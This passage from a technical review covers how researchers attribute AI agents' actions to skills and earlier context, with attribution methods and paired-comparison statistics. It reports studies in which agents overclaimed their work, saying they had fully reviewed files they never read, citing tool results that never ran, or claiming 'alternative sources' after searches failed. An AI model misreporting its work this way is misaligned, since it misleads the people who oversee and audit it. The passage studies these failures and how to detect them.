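| The reasoning contains the phrase "forward chain" | 7% | 37% | 8% |
| The reasoning resembles the skill's text | 49% | 31% | 45% |
| Another language model judges that the skill affected the answer | 76% | 31% | 69% |

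None of them was meaningfully better than chance. The models' own claims had high recall, but flagging 95% of runs at random would also find about 95% of the cases. The 34% base rate is puzzling because it is higher than the average for any one condition in the paper's full results. For instance, the correct skill changed 29% of the logic answers.

Here too, many answers may have changed simply because the prompt was different, rather than because the model relied on the skill. If so, detectors that read the reasoning could not be expected to identify those answers, however well they detect a model following the skill. A fairer test would use repeated runs to find problems where the skill consistently changes the answer, then check whether the detectors identify them.

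Programs that interpret reasoning can also introduce errors. In Wang's poker experiments, a simple program inferred the agent's intention from phrases such as "should raise". By this measure, Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted its stated intention 26% of the time. The figure fell to 0.7% when the agent had to state its decision on a labelled line, because the program had often mistaken an option that the agent mentioned and then rejected for its intention. Developers can therefore check an agent's claims more reliably by asking for them in a fixed format.

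### Teams that lose track of a skill

Skills are harder to trace when several agents work together. For the logic problems, Hu and colleagues set up teams with four roles: one agent handled the facts, one the rules, one checked the work, and one combined the results. Only one specialist received the skill. After the team had answered, it had to name the most influential agent, the skills used and the agent that supplied each skill. The researchers then removed the skill from that specialist and ran the team again. The results for the six models that also did the mathematics were:

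| Model used by the team | Answer changed when the skill was removed | Answer changed and the team misnamed the skill or its source | Team named the right skill and source | Team named a skill or source when it had no skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33% | 33% | 1% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25% | 20% | 17% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 39% | 39% | 0% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3% | 3% | 8% | 100% |
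| GPT-5-mini | 1% | 0% | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 11% | 11% | 7% | 100% |

Hu and colleagues use the term "skill laundering" for cases where a skill changes the team's answer but the team fails to name the skill and its source. In one example, the rule specialist had a skill called Forward Chaining, and removing it changed the team's answer from "true" to "false". The team correctly credited the rule specialist but listed the skills as "logical reasoning" and "derivation". A specialist can pass on a conclusion without mentioning the skill behind it, and the agent that writes the final report may then be unable to name the skill. Giving the skill to every specialist did not reliably help.

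Across the logic and mathematics problems, these six teams named a skill or source in 77% to 100% of cases when nobody had given them a skill. Among the other six logic teams, the lowest rate was 59%. These rates are less surprising given that the form asked for skills and their sources, and that a generic answer such as "logical reasoning" or the name of an agent alone would count as a false report. Still, the result shows that such a form cannot serve as a record of which skills a team had.

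Developers also could not rely on the teams to say which agent had mattered most. Hu and colleagues removed each logic specialist in turn to find the one whose absence changed the most answers. The share of cases in which a team named a different agent ranged from 2% to 99%. These extremes may arise because the comparison uses one top contributor for the whole set of problems, so a team that names the same agent every time will look almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong.

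In a real system, the harness gives each agent its skill, so it could attach the skill's name and version to every message that agent sends. Nobody would then have to rely on the team's memory. Finding out whether the skill changed the answer would still require a comparison.

### Claims that a log can check

BACKTRACE used short problems and put fixed text skills directly into the prompt, so the models did not have to find a skill, decide whether to open it, or apply it over many steps. The most recent models tested were small versions of GPT-5.4. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about how the strongest current agents describe their use of skills in long tasks.

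When an agent has to open a skill file to read it, the log records whether it did so, which can be enough to refute some of the agent's claims without a second run. *OpenSkillEval* (2026) examined 100 tasks per agent and found that agents opened the relevant skill file in only about 48% of cases. If an agent says it followed the detailed instructions in a file it never opened, the claim is false, although the skill's description may still have influenced the agent.

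Recent models do make false claims about their own work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files and compared their final reports with the logs. The twelve models included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had entered the agent's context. By this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap in its report.

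A false claim may come from the harness as well as from the model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) studied agents that reported results from tools that had never run. Among the failed runs of closed models from OpenAI, Google and other companies, no tool ran in 469. In 462 of these, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same reply. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer contained the result the model expected. The remedy is to make the harness stop the model after each request and wait for the tool's result.

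## Measuring which earlier text led to an action

A log can show that an agent never opened a file it claims to have followed, but it is less useful for files the agent did open. Before the spreadsheet agent chose month-first, it had read the twenty rows, the text of *clean-dates* and its own notes, any of which could have led to the choice. Context attribution methods score each part of a model's input by its effect on what the model writes. Most keep the action fixed and calculate how much less probable it becomes when some of the earlier text is removed.

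Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, adapted this idea to agents. Methods for locating errors need a failed run, but this one applies to any action. In one of their examples, an agent refunds a customer who only asked about a delayed parcel. The customer may be happy and the log contains no error, but the company would still want to know why the agent issued the refund.

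### Revealing the run piece by piece

Qian and colleagues first cut the trajectory into pieces C₁, C₂ and so on, each consisting of one observation or one action. The last piece is the action to explain, a. They give the model the first piece and calculate the probability that it would write a next, then do the same with the first two pieces, the first three, and so on:

ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

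The model doesn't write anything new. It processes the recorded text of the action, and the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens is ψ. The score of each piece is the change it brings:

gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁, for i = 2, 3, …

Here is the spreadsheet run with invented log-probabilities. Each tool call and its result count together as one piece. The action is the call that runs the conversion script with the month-first setting.

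| Piece | ψ | Probability of the action | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. System prompt, skill descriptions and user's request | −7.0 | 0.09% | – |
| 2. The first twenty rows | −5.2 | 0.55% | 1.8 |
| 3. The text of *clean-dates* | −1.2 | 30% | 4.0 |
| 4. The agent's note that no first number is above 12 | −0.1 | 90% | 1.1 |

The text of *clean-dates* has the highest score. It made the call about 55 times as probable (e⁴), and it accounts for more than half of the total rise of 6.9.

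The call contains both the script's name and the date setting, and ψ is the sum of their log-probabilities, so the skill can raise ψ without having caused the wrong date format. Suppose the setting contributes −0.2 both before and after the agent opens the skill, which means the model would choose month-first 82% of the time either way. If the script's name contributes −5.0 before and −1.0 after, it accounts for the entire gain. The agent would then have got the script's name from the skill and its preference for month-first from somewhere else.

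### Scoring sentences within a piece

The second stage scores the sentences in each high-scoring piece. If C≤ᵢ is all the text up to the end of that piece, a sentence s gets two scores:

Drop(s) = log p(a | C≤ᵢ) − log p(a | C≤ᵢ without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | C≤ᵢ)

Drop is the loss when the sentence is removed. Hold is high when the sentence supports the action well on its own. Qian and colleagues add the two, and the term they share cancels:

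Drop(s) + Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | C≤ᵢ without s)

The total therefore compares how probable the action is given only this sentence with how probable it is given everything else. For three sentences in *clean-dates*, again with invented figures:

| Sentence | Log-probability without it | Log-probability with it alone | Drop | Hold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The twenty-row rule | −1.4 | −6.2 | 0.2 | −5.0 | −4.8 |
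| The instruction to run the script | −4.0 | −4.4 | 2.8 | −3.2 | −0.4 |
| The instruction to report the number of cells converted | −1.3 | −9.2 | 0.1 | −8.0 | −7.9 |

Only the ranking matters, so the negative totals are not a problem. The instruction to run the script ranks first, and removing the twenty-row rule has very little effect.

### The chair and the storm

In one of Qian and colleagues' cases, the agent is a family financial assistant set up to be extremely frugal. It advised the user to look for something cheaper than an expensive gaming laptop, but the user bought the laptop and reported a month later that it had helped to earn $800. When the user later asked about a $1,000 ergonomic chair, the agent recommended it. The user's report about the laptop scored highest of any piece of earlier text, and the sentence about the $800 ranked first within it. Qian and colleagues conclude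 that the agent had generalised too broadly from a single success.

In another case, an agent monitors a parcel delivery and keeps the weather, the risk level and the delivery location in its memory. The user reports a heavy rainstorm, and the agent moves the delivery from the front door to the garage, as its instructions require. The step in which the agent retrieved its updated memory scored highest, and within that step the entries for high risk and heavy rain scored highest.

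In both cases, new information changed what the agent did. The scores identify that information, but a person has to judge that a storm is a good reason to move a parcel and that a profitable laptop is a poor reason to buy a chair. The highest-scoring text for the chair was the user's original report, while for the storm it went only as far back as the agent's own record of what the user had said.

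A third case shows how such scores can help check an agent's self-report. The user asked for a training manual based on a particular academic report and described the report's main findings. The agent's searches found nothing, but it said it had used "alternative sources" and wrote the manual. The user's request had the highest score, which suggests that the agent built the manual from it.

### Removal, surrogate models and gradients

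Qian and colleagues compared their sentence scores with three older methods, including leave-one-out, which removes one sentence at a time from the context and records how much the log-probability of the response falls. A context of 98 sentences needs 99 runs of the model, including one with nothing removed. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces this computation by reusing stored calculations, testing groups of sentences before single ones, and using a smaller model in place of the original. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once.

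*ContextCite* (2024) removes random sets of sentences and fits a linear model, called a surrogate, that predicts the probability of the response based on which sentences remain. Each sentence's score is its weight in the surrogate. The fitting procedure favours surrogates in which most weights are zero, so it can work with fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences.

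Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the response's probability is to a small change in the numbers that represent each token. One backward pass through the model gives this sensitivity for every token, but it requires access to the model's weights and a lot of memory. Qian and colleagues ran out of memory on some of their longer cases.

The researchers used eight trajectories in their test, seven of which they designed themselves. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, produced the trajectories and supplied the probabilities. Five people independently marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and only sentences that all five marked counted as correct. The top-ranked sentence was correct 94% of the time with Drop and Hold, and 81% with either leave-one-out or ContextCite.

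Those figures match 15 out of 16 and 13 out of 16, so the lead probably comes from two pieces of text. The test also covers only the second stage. Qian and colleagues offer only the case studies as evidence for the first stage, which chooses the pieces.

### Readers' agreement and measured causes

When five people all pick the same sentence to explain an action, their agreement is evidence that the explanation is plausible, rather than faithful. Requiring unanimity also favours obvious sentences. If a skill description about number formats had made an agent more likely to write 45301 instead of 10, as Tank and Nama suspect, five readers would probably not have marked it.

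Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, tested the first stage on a much larger set of 1,351 trajectories. Language models labelled the main cause of one action in each trajectory, and people reviewed the labels. These labels are also judgements rather than measured causes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some trajectories have other plausible explanations. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first.

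| Behaviour to explain | Trajectories scored | Revealing in order | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the user's task | 409 | 62% | 37% |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 34% | 54% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 409 | 15% | 70% |
| All | 1,349 | 37% | 54% |

Leave-one-out's apparent overall advantage over revealing in order depends on where the cause is. In 511 of the trajectories (38%), the labelled cause was the last piece before the action, so always naming the last piece would be right slightly more often than revealing in order. When the last piece caused an unsafe action or refusal, leave-one-out was right 90% of the time and revealing in order 29%. When at least one other piece came between the cause and the action, the figures were 30% and 32% across all three behaviours, so neither method is reliable for the distant causes that make long runs hard to explain.

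### Order and repetition

The gain of a piece depends on what came before it. The table shows two invented situations in which pieces A and B together raise the log-probability of an action from −5 to −1.

| | A and B state the same necessary fact | A and B each hold half of what is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability with A alone | −1 | −5 |
| Log-probability with B alone | −1 | −5 |
| Gains if A comes first | A 4, B 0 | A 0, B 4 |
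| Gains if B comes first | A 0, B 4 | A 4, B 0 |
| Leave-one-out scores | A 0, B 0 | A 4, B 4 |

When two pieces of text repeat the same fact, adding them in order credits the rise to whichever came first, and leave-one-out gives both zero because the other is still there. When the agent needs both pieces, leave-one-out credits each with the entire rise. Shapley values, which average over all possible orders, give each piece half the rise in both situations.

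Agents' runs often contain the same information more than once because agents keep notes on what they read. If the spreadsheet agent's note says that the column is month-first, removing the twenty-row rule may change little, even if the agent wrote the note because of the rule. *MemCredit* (2026) handles this for stored memories by measuring each memory's credit relative to randomly chosen sets of the other memories in the context.

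Qian and colleagues defend the fixed order because later tool calls and memory updates depend on earlier ones. That is a good reason to reveal pieces in order to find out when the action became likely. But when the agent acted, it had the whole context, including anything that had made an earlier piece redundant.

### Skill descriptions in the opening prompt

The first stage calculates gains only from the second piece onward, so the skill descriptions in the system prompt get no score. The spreadsheet example therefore can't show whether the description of *clean-dates* had already made month-first more likely. The second stage can't show this either, because it examines only pieces that scored highly in the first.

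One remedy is to split the prompt so that each skill description is a separate piece. The descriptions have no meaningful order, so it would make more sense to remove each one in turn than to reveal them one by one. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, did something similar with the rules in customer-service agents' system prompts, which they divided into short passages. Their system identified the right passage for 86% of the questions about which rule an action was based on, compared with 54% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it was given the whole trajectory. Skill descriptions can be important too. In one trajectory in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, an agent refuses to run a malicious skill, and the labelled cause is the skill's description.

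### Hosted models and more specific questions

Many companies that host models don't reveal the probability of a given text, so their customers cannot calculate ψ at all. Liu and colleagues avoid this by using a small open model in place of the one that acted. Their method also lets an auditor ask about one part of an action, such as where a reservation number came from:

1. A program writes an alternative action without the part in question, such as proceeding without committing to that number.
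2. The small model reads the history and a choice between the real action and the alternative, labelled A and B. The program records how strongly the model favours the real one, then swaps the labels and takes the average.
3. A gradient shows how sensitive this preference is to each token in the history.
4. The program gives more weight to tokens whose meaning is close to the question's, then adds up the scores within each piece. It divides each total by the square root of the piece's length so that long pieces don't win just by being long.

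In the spreadsheet example, the alternative would be to run the same script without committing to month-first dates. Both options would include the script's name, so the name should contribute much less to the result.

Liu and colleagues tested this with three small models on 1,041 questions about actions by GPT-4.1. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled source first.

| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B | Average passes through the model |
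|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing in order | 26% | 0.1% | 7% | 41 |
| Leave-one-out | 45% | 32% | 34% | 41 |
| ContextCite | 42% | 38% | 37% | 64 |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 38% | 57% | 54% | 3 |

The older methods were at a disadvantage because they cannot take the question into account. The 0.1% for revealing in order is one question out of 1,041. The right source was among the top three 42% of the time, which suggests that an irrelevant piece nearly always came first.

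A combination of the three small models, with a fourth to settle disagreements, found the right source for 64.5% of the questions. The best result from prompting a large model was 60.4%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The combination was much worse at tracing where a value came from (37% against 68%). In nearly three-quarters of those errors, it picked a later mention of the value. For example, it traced a ZIP code to a step that reused it instead of the tool result where it first appeared.

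These labels have the same weakness as the others. Reviewers flagged 17.6% of them because another source was also plausible. A separate comparison used actions by Qwen3.5-9B. Two Granite models often disagreed with Qwen about what to do but ranked the labelled sources better than Qwen did. If the scores measured what had influenced Qwen, Qwen should have been the best model to calculate them with. More likely, a model can match the labels by finding text that justifies the action, which any capable reader can do. Finding such text is useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a refund had a basis in company policy, but a stand-in model could easily miss a habit peculiar to the model that acted, such as reading dates month-first.

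### Checks that do not need labels

Another way to test attribution scores is to act on them and see whether the agent improves. In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) score each tool by how much the log-probability of the agent's answer falls when the tool's output is removed. If a later tool used that output, they rerun the later tool without it, so that no trace of it remains in the context. They average the scores over many requests of the same type and keep only the highest-scoring tools. On an artificial benchmark with seven useful tools and eight distractors, this raised the accuracy of all eight models tested by 3.8 to 25 percentage points. The scores don't use the correct answers, although Zhang and colleagues used some to decide how many tools to keep. The result shows that the scores are useful on average, but a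 single score could still be wrong about a particular action.

A more direct check is to replay the run with a changed history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody should claim an agent acted because of something in its history without evidence from such a replay, or from a method that has been tested against replays. Recalculating the recorded action's probability can show that the action would have been less likely, but not what the agent would have done instead.

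Replay also works without access to probabilities, because it only requires counting how often each action occurs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that resamples one step, runs the agent from there and measures how the range of outcomes shifts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the tool's validation used only two synthetic examples. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses replay to test the effect of changing the context at a single decision. But counting is less sensitive than reading probabilities. In the spreadsheet example, the twenty rows raised the probability of the call from 0.09% to 0.55%, but 100 samples would probably not include a single such call at either level.

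Restarting a run accurately is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of 24 states in a test environment where tools fail at random, and restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The snapshots omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original. Anyone who tests an edited history should therefore also restore the unedited one and check that it behaves like the original run.

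Deleting a passage to test its effect also shortens the context, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest trying neutral text of the same length too. They also recommend testing whether a passage's apparent source matters. In one experiment they cite, a model explicitly corrected wrong claims from its own reasoning 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they were presented, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or memory. A skill's text could likewise have a different effect in the system prompt than in a tool result, and a score for its sentences would not show why.

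### Scoring the text of skills

Little of this work scores skills directly. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) comes close. It describes a system for coding agents that finds suspicious actions in trajectories and traces them to the skill contents that guided them. According to the paper, a faulty instruction may not be recognisable from its wording, because the agent decides whether and how to follow it. The fault becomes visible only in the agent's actions, which tend to recur across related tasks. For *clean-dates*, that would mean checking whether the same wrong setting appears in several British files before attributing it to the twenty-row rule.

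*Not All Skills Help* (2026) scores whole skills by their effect on tasks. In one skill, the agent checks that names in a note match the right contacts before it requests payments. The skill's average score was close to zero (−0.03), but it scored +0.50 on tasks about shared expenses, where the check caught real confusions between names, and −0.67 on single-app tasks, where it made the agent look up irrelevant contacts.

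## Testing whether a skill changed the result

A paired comparison, running the same tasks with and without *clean-dates*, directly tests whether the skill changed the totals. Hu and colleagues used such comparisons to check models' statements about individual answers. Developers more often use them to decide whether to keep a skill, which requires many tasks.

### How to run a paired comparison

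An arm is one version of the setup, such as the agent without *clean-dates*. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the question, because it determines the arms. "Should we install this library?" and "Does this skill help once the agent opens it?" need different comparisons.
2. Keep everything else the same: the model version, harness, prompt, sampling settings, tools, starting files, grading program, and limits on steps, time and tokens.
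3. Run every task several times in each arm, mixing the arms in random order over the same period.
4. For each task, subtract the success rate without the skill from the rate with it, then average these differences over the tasks.
5. Report the gains and regressions as well as the average, with an interval that shows how uncertain the average is.

If an agent keeps its memory between runs, the second run of a task could use notes from the first, and nobody could tell whether the notes or the skill had helped. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned benchmark of scientific tasks that has no results yet. In its main comparison, each run starts in a new workspace with memory off.

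Saved results from an earlier test are a poor substitute for new runs without the skill. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) simulated a registry that tests skills before listing them. When the registry compared new runs with the skill against an outdated baseline, it accepted useless skills 65% to 99% of the time, whichever decision rule it used.

Suppose a developer tests *clean-dates* on 100 date columns, once per arm, and counts 12 gains and 3 regressions. The average effect is (12 − 3)/100, or +9 percentage points. If the skill made no difference, each of the 15 changed results would be equally likely to be a gain or a regression, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time (the exact McNemar test). To get an interval, a program draws 100 columns at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the effect.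 Over thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the results run from about +2 to +16 points.

These calculations assume that the developer chose the number of tasks in advance. In Chettupalli and Dingari's simulations, a registry repeated a standard t-test after every pair of runs and stopped as soon as the result looked significant. It accepted 20% to 34.5% of useless skills instead of the intended 5%.

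Their alternative is a betting test, which lets the tester stop early. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets on the skill before each new task. In a simple version, a gain multiplies the stake by 1.25, a regression multiplies it by 0.75, and an unchanged result leaves it the same. The tester can accept the skill as soon as the stake reaches 20, for example after fourteen gains in a row, because the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5% if the skill doesn't help.

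### Differences that arise by chance

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's results vary when the setup stays the same. They tested three models in two harnesses on 500 software-repair tasks, with ten passes through the tasks at each of two sampling settings. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical passes. Results still varied when the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, was set to zero.

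In one pair of runs at zero temperature, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens. One run then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class", looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. The other continued with "Let me check the Django source code", searched the whole folder and solved the task. If a skill had been installed in the second run but not the first, the difference would have looked like a gain from the skill.

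Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation and 500 tasks, a developer would need about nine passes per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 passes for a 1-point improvement. With 100 similar tasks, the developer would need about five times as many passes.

Extra runs don't make up for having too few tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports that repeated runs could narrow the interval around a model's score on coding problems by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. The rest of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems. Repeats should help more in a paired comparison, because subtracting the paired scores removes differences in difficulty between tasks. But three runs on each of 50 tasks still don't amount to 150 tasks, so the program that calculates the interval should resample whole tasks, as in the example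 above.

Many tests of individual skills are too small to detect modest effects. Using results from SkillsBench, Chettupalli and Dingari estimate that their betting test would need 56 task variants to confirm the benefit of the median helpful skill, but the benchmark provides 18 pairs per skill. They also cite SWE-Skills-Bench, which found no significant effect for 92 of 98 skills. It tested each skill on ten units, so some of those 92 could help or harm agents by amounts too small to detect reliably.

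### Separating descriptions from bodies

Tank and Nama recommend comparing three arms: no library, skill descriptions only, and the full library. This separates the effect of the descriptions from the effect of the skill bodies. Dong and colleagues' design suggests a fourth arm, in which a person picks the right skills for each task.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Full library minus no library | The effect of installing the library |
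| Descriptions only minus no library | The effect of the descriptions on an agent that cannot open any skill |
| Full library minus descriptions only | The effect of being able to open the bodies |
| Hand-picked skills minus full library | What the agent loses by having to find the right skills itself |

SkillsBench found that giving agents hand-picked skills raised their average pass rate from 33.9% without skills to 50.5%. This is good evidence that suitable skills can help, but a deployed agent that has to search a library for them may gain less.

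*Memory-Skill Isomorphism* (2026) describes a small experiment in which agents avoided a particular error in eight out of eight runs when they had only a skill's description, and in seven out of eight when the skill's body was also available. But no agent opened the body before acting, so both arms in effect tested the description, and no arm omitted the description. Developers should check the log to confirm that the arms differed in practice.

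Another useful control is a placebo, a skill of similar length with no useful instructions. In Chettupalli and Dingari's tests with live models, one placebo raised the pass rate and their procedure accepted it. Comparing results with and without a skill can show that adding its text helps, but a placebo is needed to show that the instructions are the reason. Liu and colleagues used placeholders as the same kind of control for descriptions.

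### Why retrieved and skipped tasks are not comparable

If a developer has logs only from the agent with skills, it is tempting to compare the tasks on which it retrieved a skill with those on which it did not. This hypothetical example shows the danger:

| | Tasks | Solved without skills | Solved with skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieved a skill | 40 | 36 (90%) | 32 (80%) |
| Agent retrieved nothing | 60 | 30 (50%) | 30 (50%) |
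| All tasks | 100 | 66 (66%) | 62 (62%) |

On the 40 tasks where the agent retrieved a skill, it solved 36 without skills and 32 with them, a drop of 10 percentage points. Over all 100 tasks, the drop was 4 points. Looking only at the run with skills makes retrieval seem to add 30 points, because the agent solved 80% of the tasks on which it retrieved a skill and 50% of the others.

The naive comparison goes wrong because the agent retrieved skills for easier tasks. Even without skills, it solved 90% of those tasks and 50% of the others, a gap of 40 points. In general:

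naive difference = gap without skills + effect on retrieved tasks − effect on skipped tasks

Here that is 40 − 10 − 0 = 30. The overall effect is the average of the two same-task effects, weighted by the number of tasks in each group: 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 0 = −4. If the agent had retrieved skills mainly for hard tasks, the naive comparison could have made a helpful library look harmful.

### How often the measures disagree

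In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) looked for such reversals in 17 models, most of them small or old by current standards. They used three samples of 80 short programming problems from MBPP+, a sample from the similar HumanEval+ benchmark, and mathematics problems from Math500. In one arm, the model could search a library of nine coding skills or eight mathematics skills, and each search added the full text of the three best matches to its context. In the other arm, they removed the search tool and the two prompt sentences that mentioned it.

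Their main measure is the same-task effect on tasks with retrieval:

(gains − regressions) / (tasks on which the agent retrieved a skill)

Four of the 17 models never retrieved coding skills, or did so too rarely to include in the comparison. Among the other 13, the naive difference and the same-task effect had opposite signs for five, six and three models in the three MBPP+ samples, respectively, and for three models on HumanEval+.

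Cho and Park emphasise the 10 of 17 disagreements in which retrieval looked helpful but the same-task effect was negative. In the other seven, the naive comparison made retrieval look harmful when the same-task effect was positive. Some disagreements are slight, such as −0.1 against +7.0 points for Qwen3-235B, and others depend on very few tasks. In one sample, DeepSeek-V3.2 retrieved skills for 78 of the 80 problems, so its naive difference of +46.2 points compares those 78 with the other two. Its same-task effect was −23.1 points, from 1 gain and 19 regressions.

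On Math500, Llama-3.3-70B had the largest reversal, from a naive difference of +14.2 points to a same-task effect of −39.4 points. It had 3 gains and 42 regressions on the 99 tasks for which it retrieved a skill. But its overall effect was −42.1 points, and the published percentages imply 240 tasks in total. Its success rate must therefore have fallen by about 44 points on the 141 tasks for which it retrieved nothing, a drop that retrieved text could not have caused.

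Qwen2.5-7B is an even clearer case because it scored 65.8 points lower when the search tool was available, even though it never retrieved a mathematics skill. Some models may handle the tool interface badly. For example, Cho and Park found traces of tool calls in some of DeepSeek-V3.2's final answers to the coding problems.

### Harm without a useful skill

Cho and Park also changed what the search tool returned to DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite on MBPP+. The table shows the effects in percentage points, compared with having no search tool.

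| What the search returned | DeepSeek, tasks with retrieval | DeepSeek, all tasks | Gemini, tasks with retrieval | Gemini, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real skills | −15.9 | −15.8 | −17.9 | −17.9 |
| Irrelevant skills | −15.1 | −15.4 | −15.4 | −17.9 |
| Misleading skills | −9.1 | −9.6 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Filler text | −10.2 | −10.8 | −5.0 | −7.1 |
| No skills | – | −10.0 | – | −15.4 |

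Even filler text lowered success on the tasks where the models received it. Both models also did much worse with a search tool that returned no skills (last row), so much of the harm seems to come from having the tool and trying to use it. The rows are not exactly comparable, because the real skills were tested on three samples of problems and the alternatives were tested three times on one sample. On the problems used for both the real skills and filler, DeepSeek did no worse with the real skills. Gemini did 4 to 14 points worse with them, although only one of its three differences was statistically clear.

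The individual failures support the same conclusion. Cho and Park asked GPT-5.5 to label the two models' 85 regressions without seeing the answers from the other arm. It labelled 64% of DeepSeek's regressions and 73% of Gemini's as showing no sign that the answer used the retrieved text. Human readers checked 50 of these cases. They often disagreed about the detailed labels, but their majority matched GPT-5.5 84% of the time on whether the answer had engaged with the skill at all. The experiments are good evidence that access to the library harmed these two models, but weak evidence that following its instructions did.

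### What pairing does not remove

Pairing by task removes differences between tasks, but two runs of the same task can still differ by chance. Zhang shows how this can mislead people who count regressions. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, with or without a skill, and the runs are independent. On average, a quarter of the pairs will be gains (solved only with the skill) and a quarter will be regressions (solved only without it), so half the results change although the skill does nothing. If the runs were not independent, the share of regressions could range from zero, when paired runs always have the same outcome, to half, when they always have opposite outcomes.

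The average effect is correctly zero in all three situations, but the developer cannot read the regression count as the share of tasks that the skill makes harder. Even with three independent runs per arm, the skill would look harmful on 34% of the tasks, and adding more tasks would not lower that figure. Zhang recommends calculating an interval for each task and reporting both the share of tasks that clearly got worse and the share that might have. A simpler check is to run the arm without skills twice and count how many results change between the two runs.

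Restricting the comparison to tasks where the agent retrieved a skill causes a more serious problem, because it can also bias the average. Suppose a skill is useless, and an agent retrieves it only when stuck, which happens by chance in half its runs. The agent succeeds in 20% of the runs where it gets stuck and 80% of the others. Each run is paired with an independent run without skills, which succeeds 50% of the time. If we compare only the tasks with retrieval, the skill appears to lower the success rate from 50% to 20%, even though it has no effect.

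| The run with skills | Success with skills | Success in the paired run without skills | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got stuck and retrieved the skill | 20% | 50% | −30 points |
| Did not get stuck | 80% | 50% | +30 points |

The useless skill appears to cost 30 points because selecting the runs with retrieval selects the unlucky ones, while their partners have average luck. Zhang divides the measured effect into three parts:

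measured effect = average effect of having the skill on these tasks + luck of the runs with it − luck of the runs without it

Here that is 0 + (20 − 50) − 0 = −30. The bias can also be positive. In Zhang's example, the agent retrieves a useless skill only in runs that would succeed anyway, so the skill appears to add 50 points.

The last two parts would cancel if chance affected both runs in a pair in the same way. Cho and Park gave both runs the same random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices, but Zhang points out that they do not explain how a shared seed would link retrieval in one run to success in the other. The link is probably weak, because the two runs had different prompts, and the runs that Bjarnason and colleagues studied soon diverged even with identical prompts.

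Selection by retrieval matters more for models that retrieved skills on only some tasks, especially where the same-task effect was small. DeepSeek-V3.2 retrieved skills on about 97% of the MBPP+ problems, which leaves little room for selection, and the effect of skills on its results is almost the same for retrieved tasks as for all tasks. Selection by retrieval also does not affect Llama-3.3-70B's loss of 42.1 points, because that loss is measured over all tasks.

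Cho and Park concede much of this in their limitations section. They write that the measure is not an unbiased causal effect or a score for a model's ability to use skills, and that it applies only to the setup they tested. They say a finer analysis would need more arms, including one with descriptions only and one that always retrieves the right skill. They also caution that their short coding and mathematics tasks may not represent agents that work over many steps. Their conclusion is less careful and presents the measure as a way to isolate "the true causal impact of retrieved knowledge".

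To measure the effect of opening a skill, a developer can replay runs from the moment the agent tries to open it. The harness loads the skill's body in some continuations and withholds it in others, while keeping the visible descriptions and remaining budget the same. In the example of the stuck agent, both groups would succeed 20% of the time, correctly showing that opening the skill had no effect. As Zhang notes, the library could still be worth installing, because its descriptions could improve every run even if the bodies did nothing.

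### Comparisons with an equal computing budget

An agent may use tokens to write, search for and read skills, and it could have used those tokens on the task itself. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that would have been a better use of them. It compares a plain web agent with three methods that learn during use: AWM stores written workflows, ASI stores short programs, and ReasoningBank stores lessons from successes and failures. The agents attempted 655 tasks on four websites in the WebArena benchmark, three times each.

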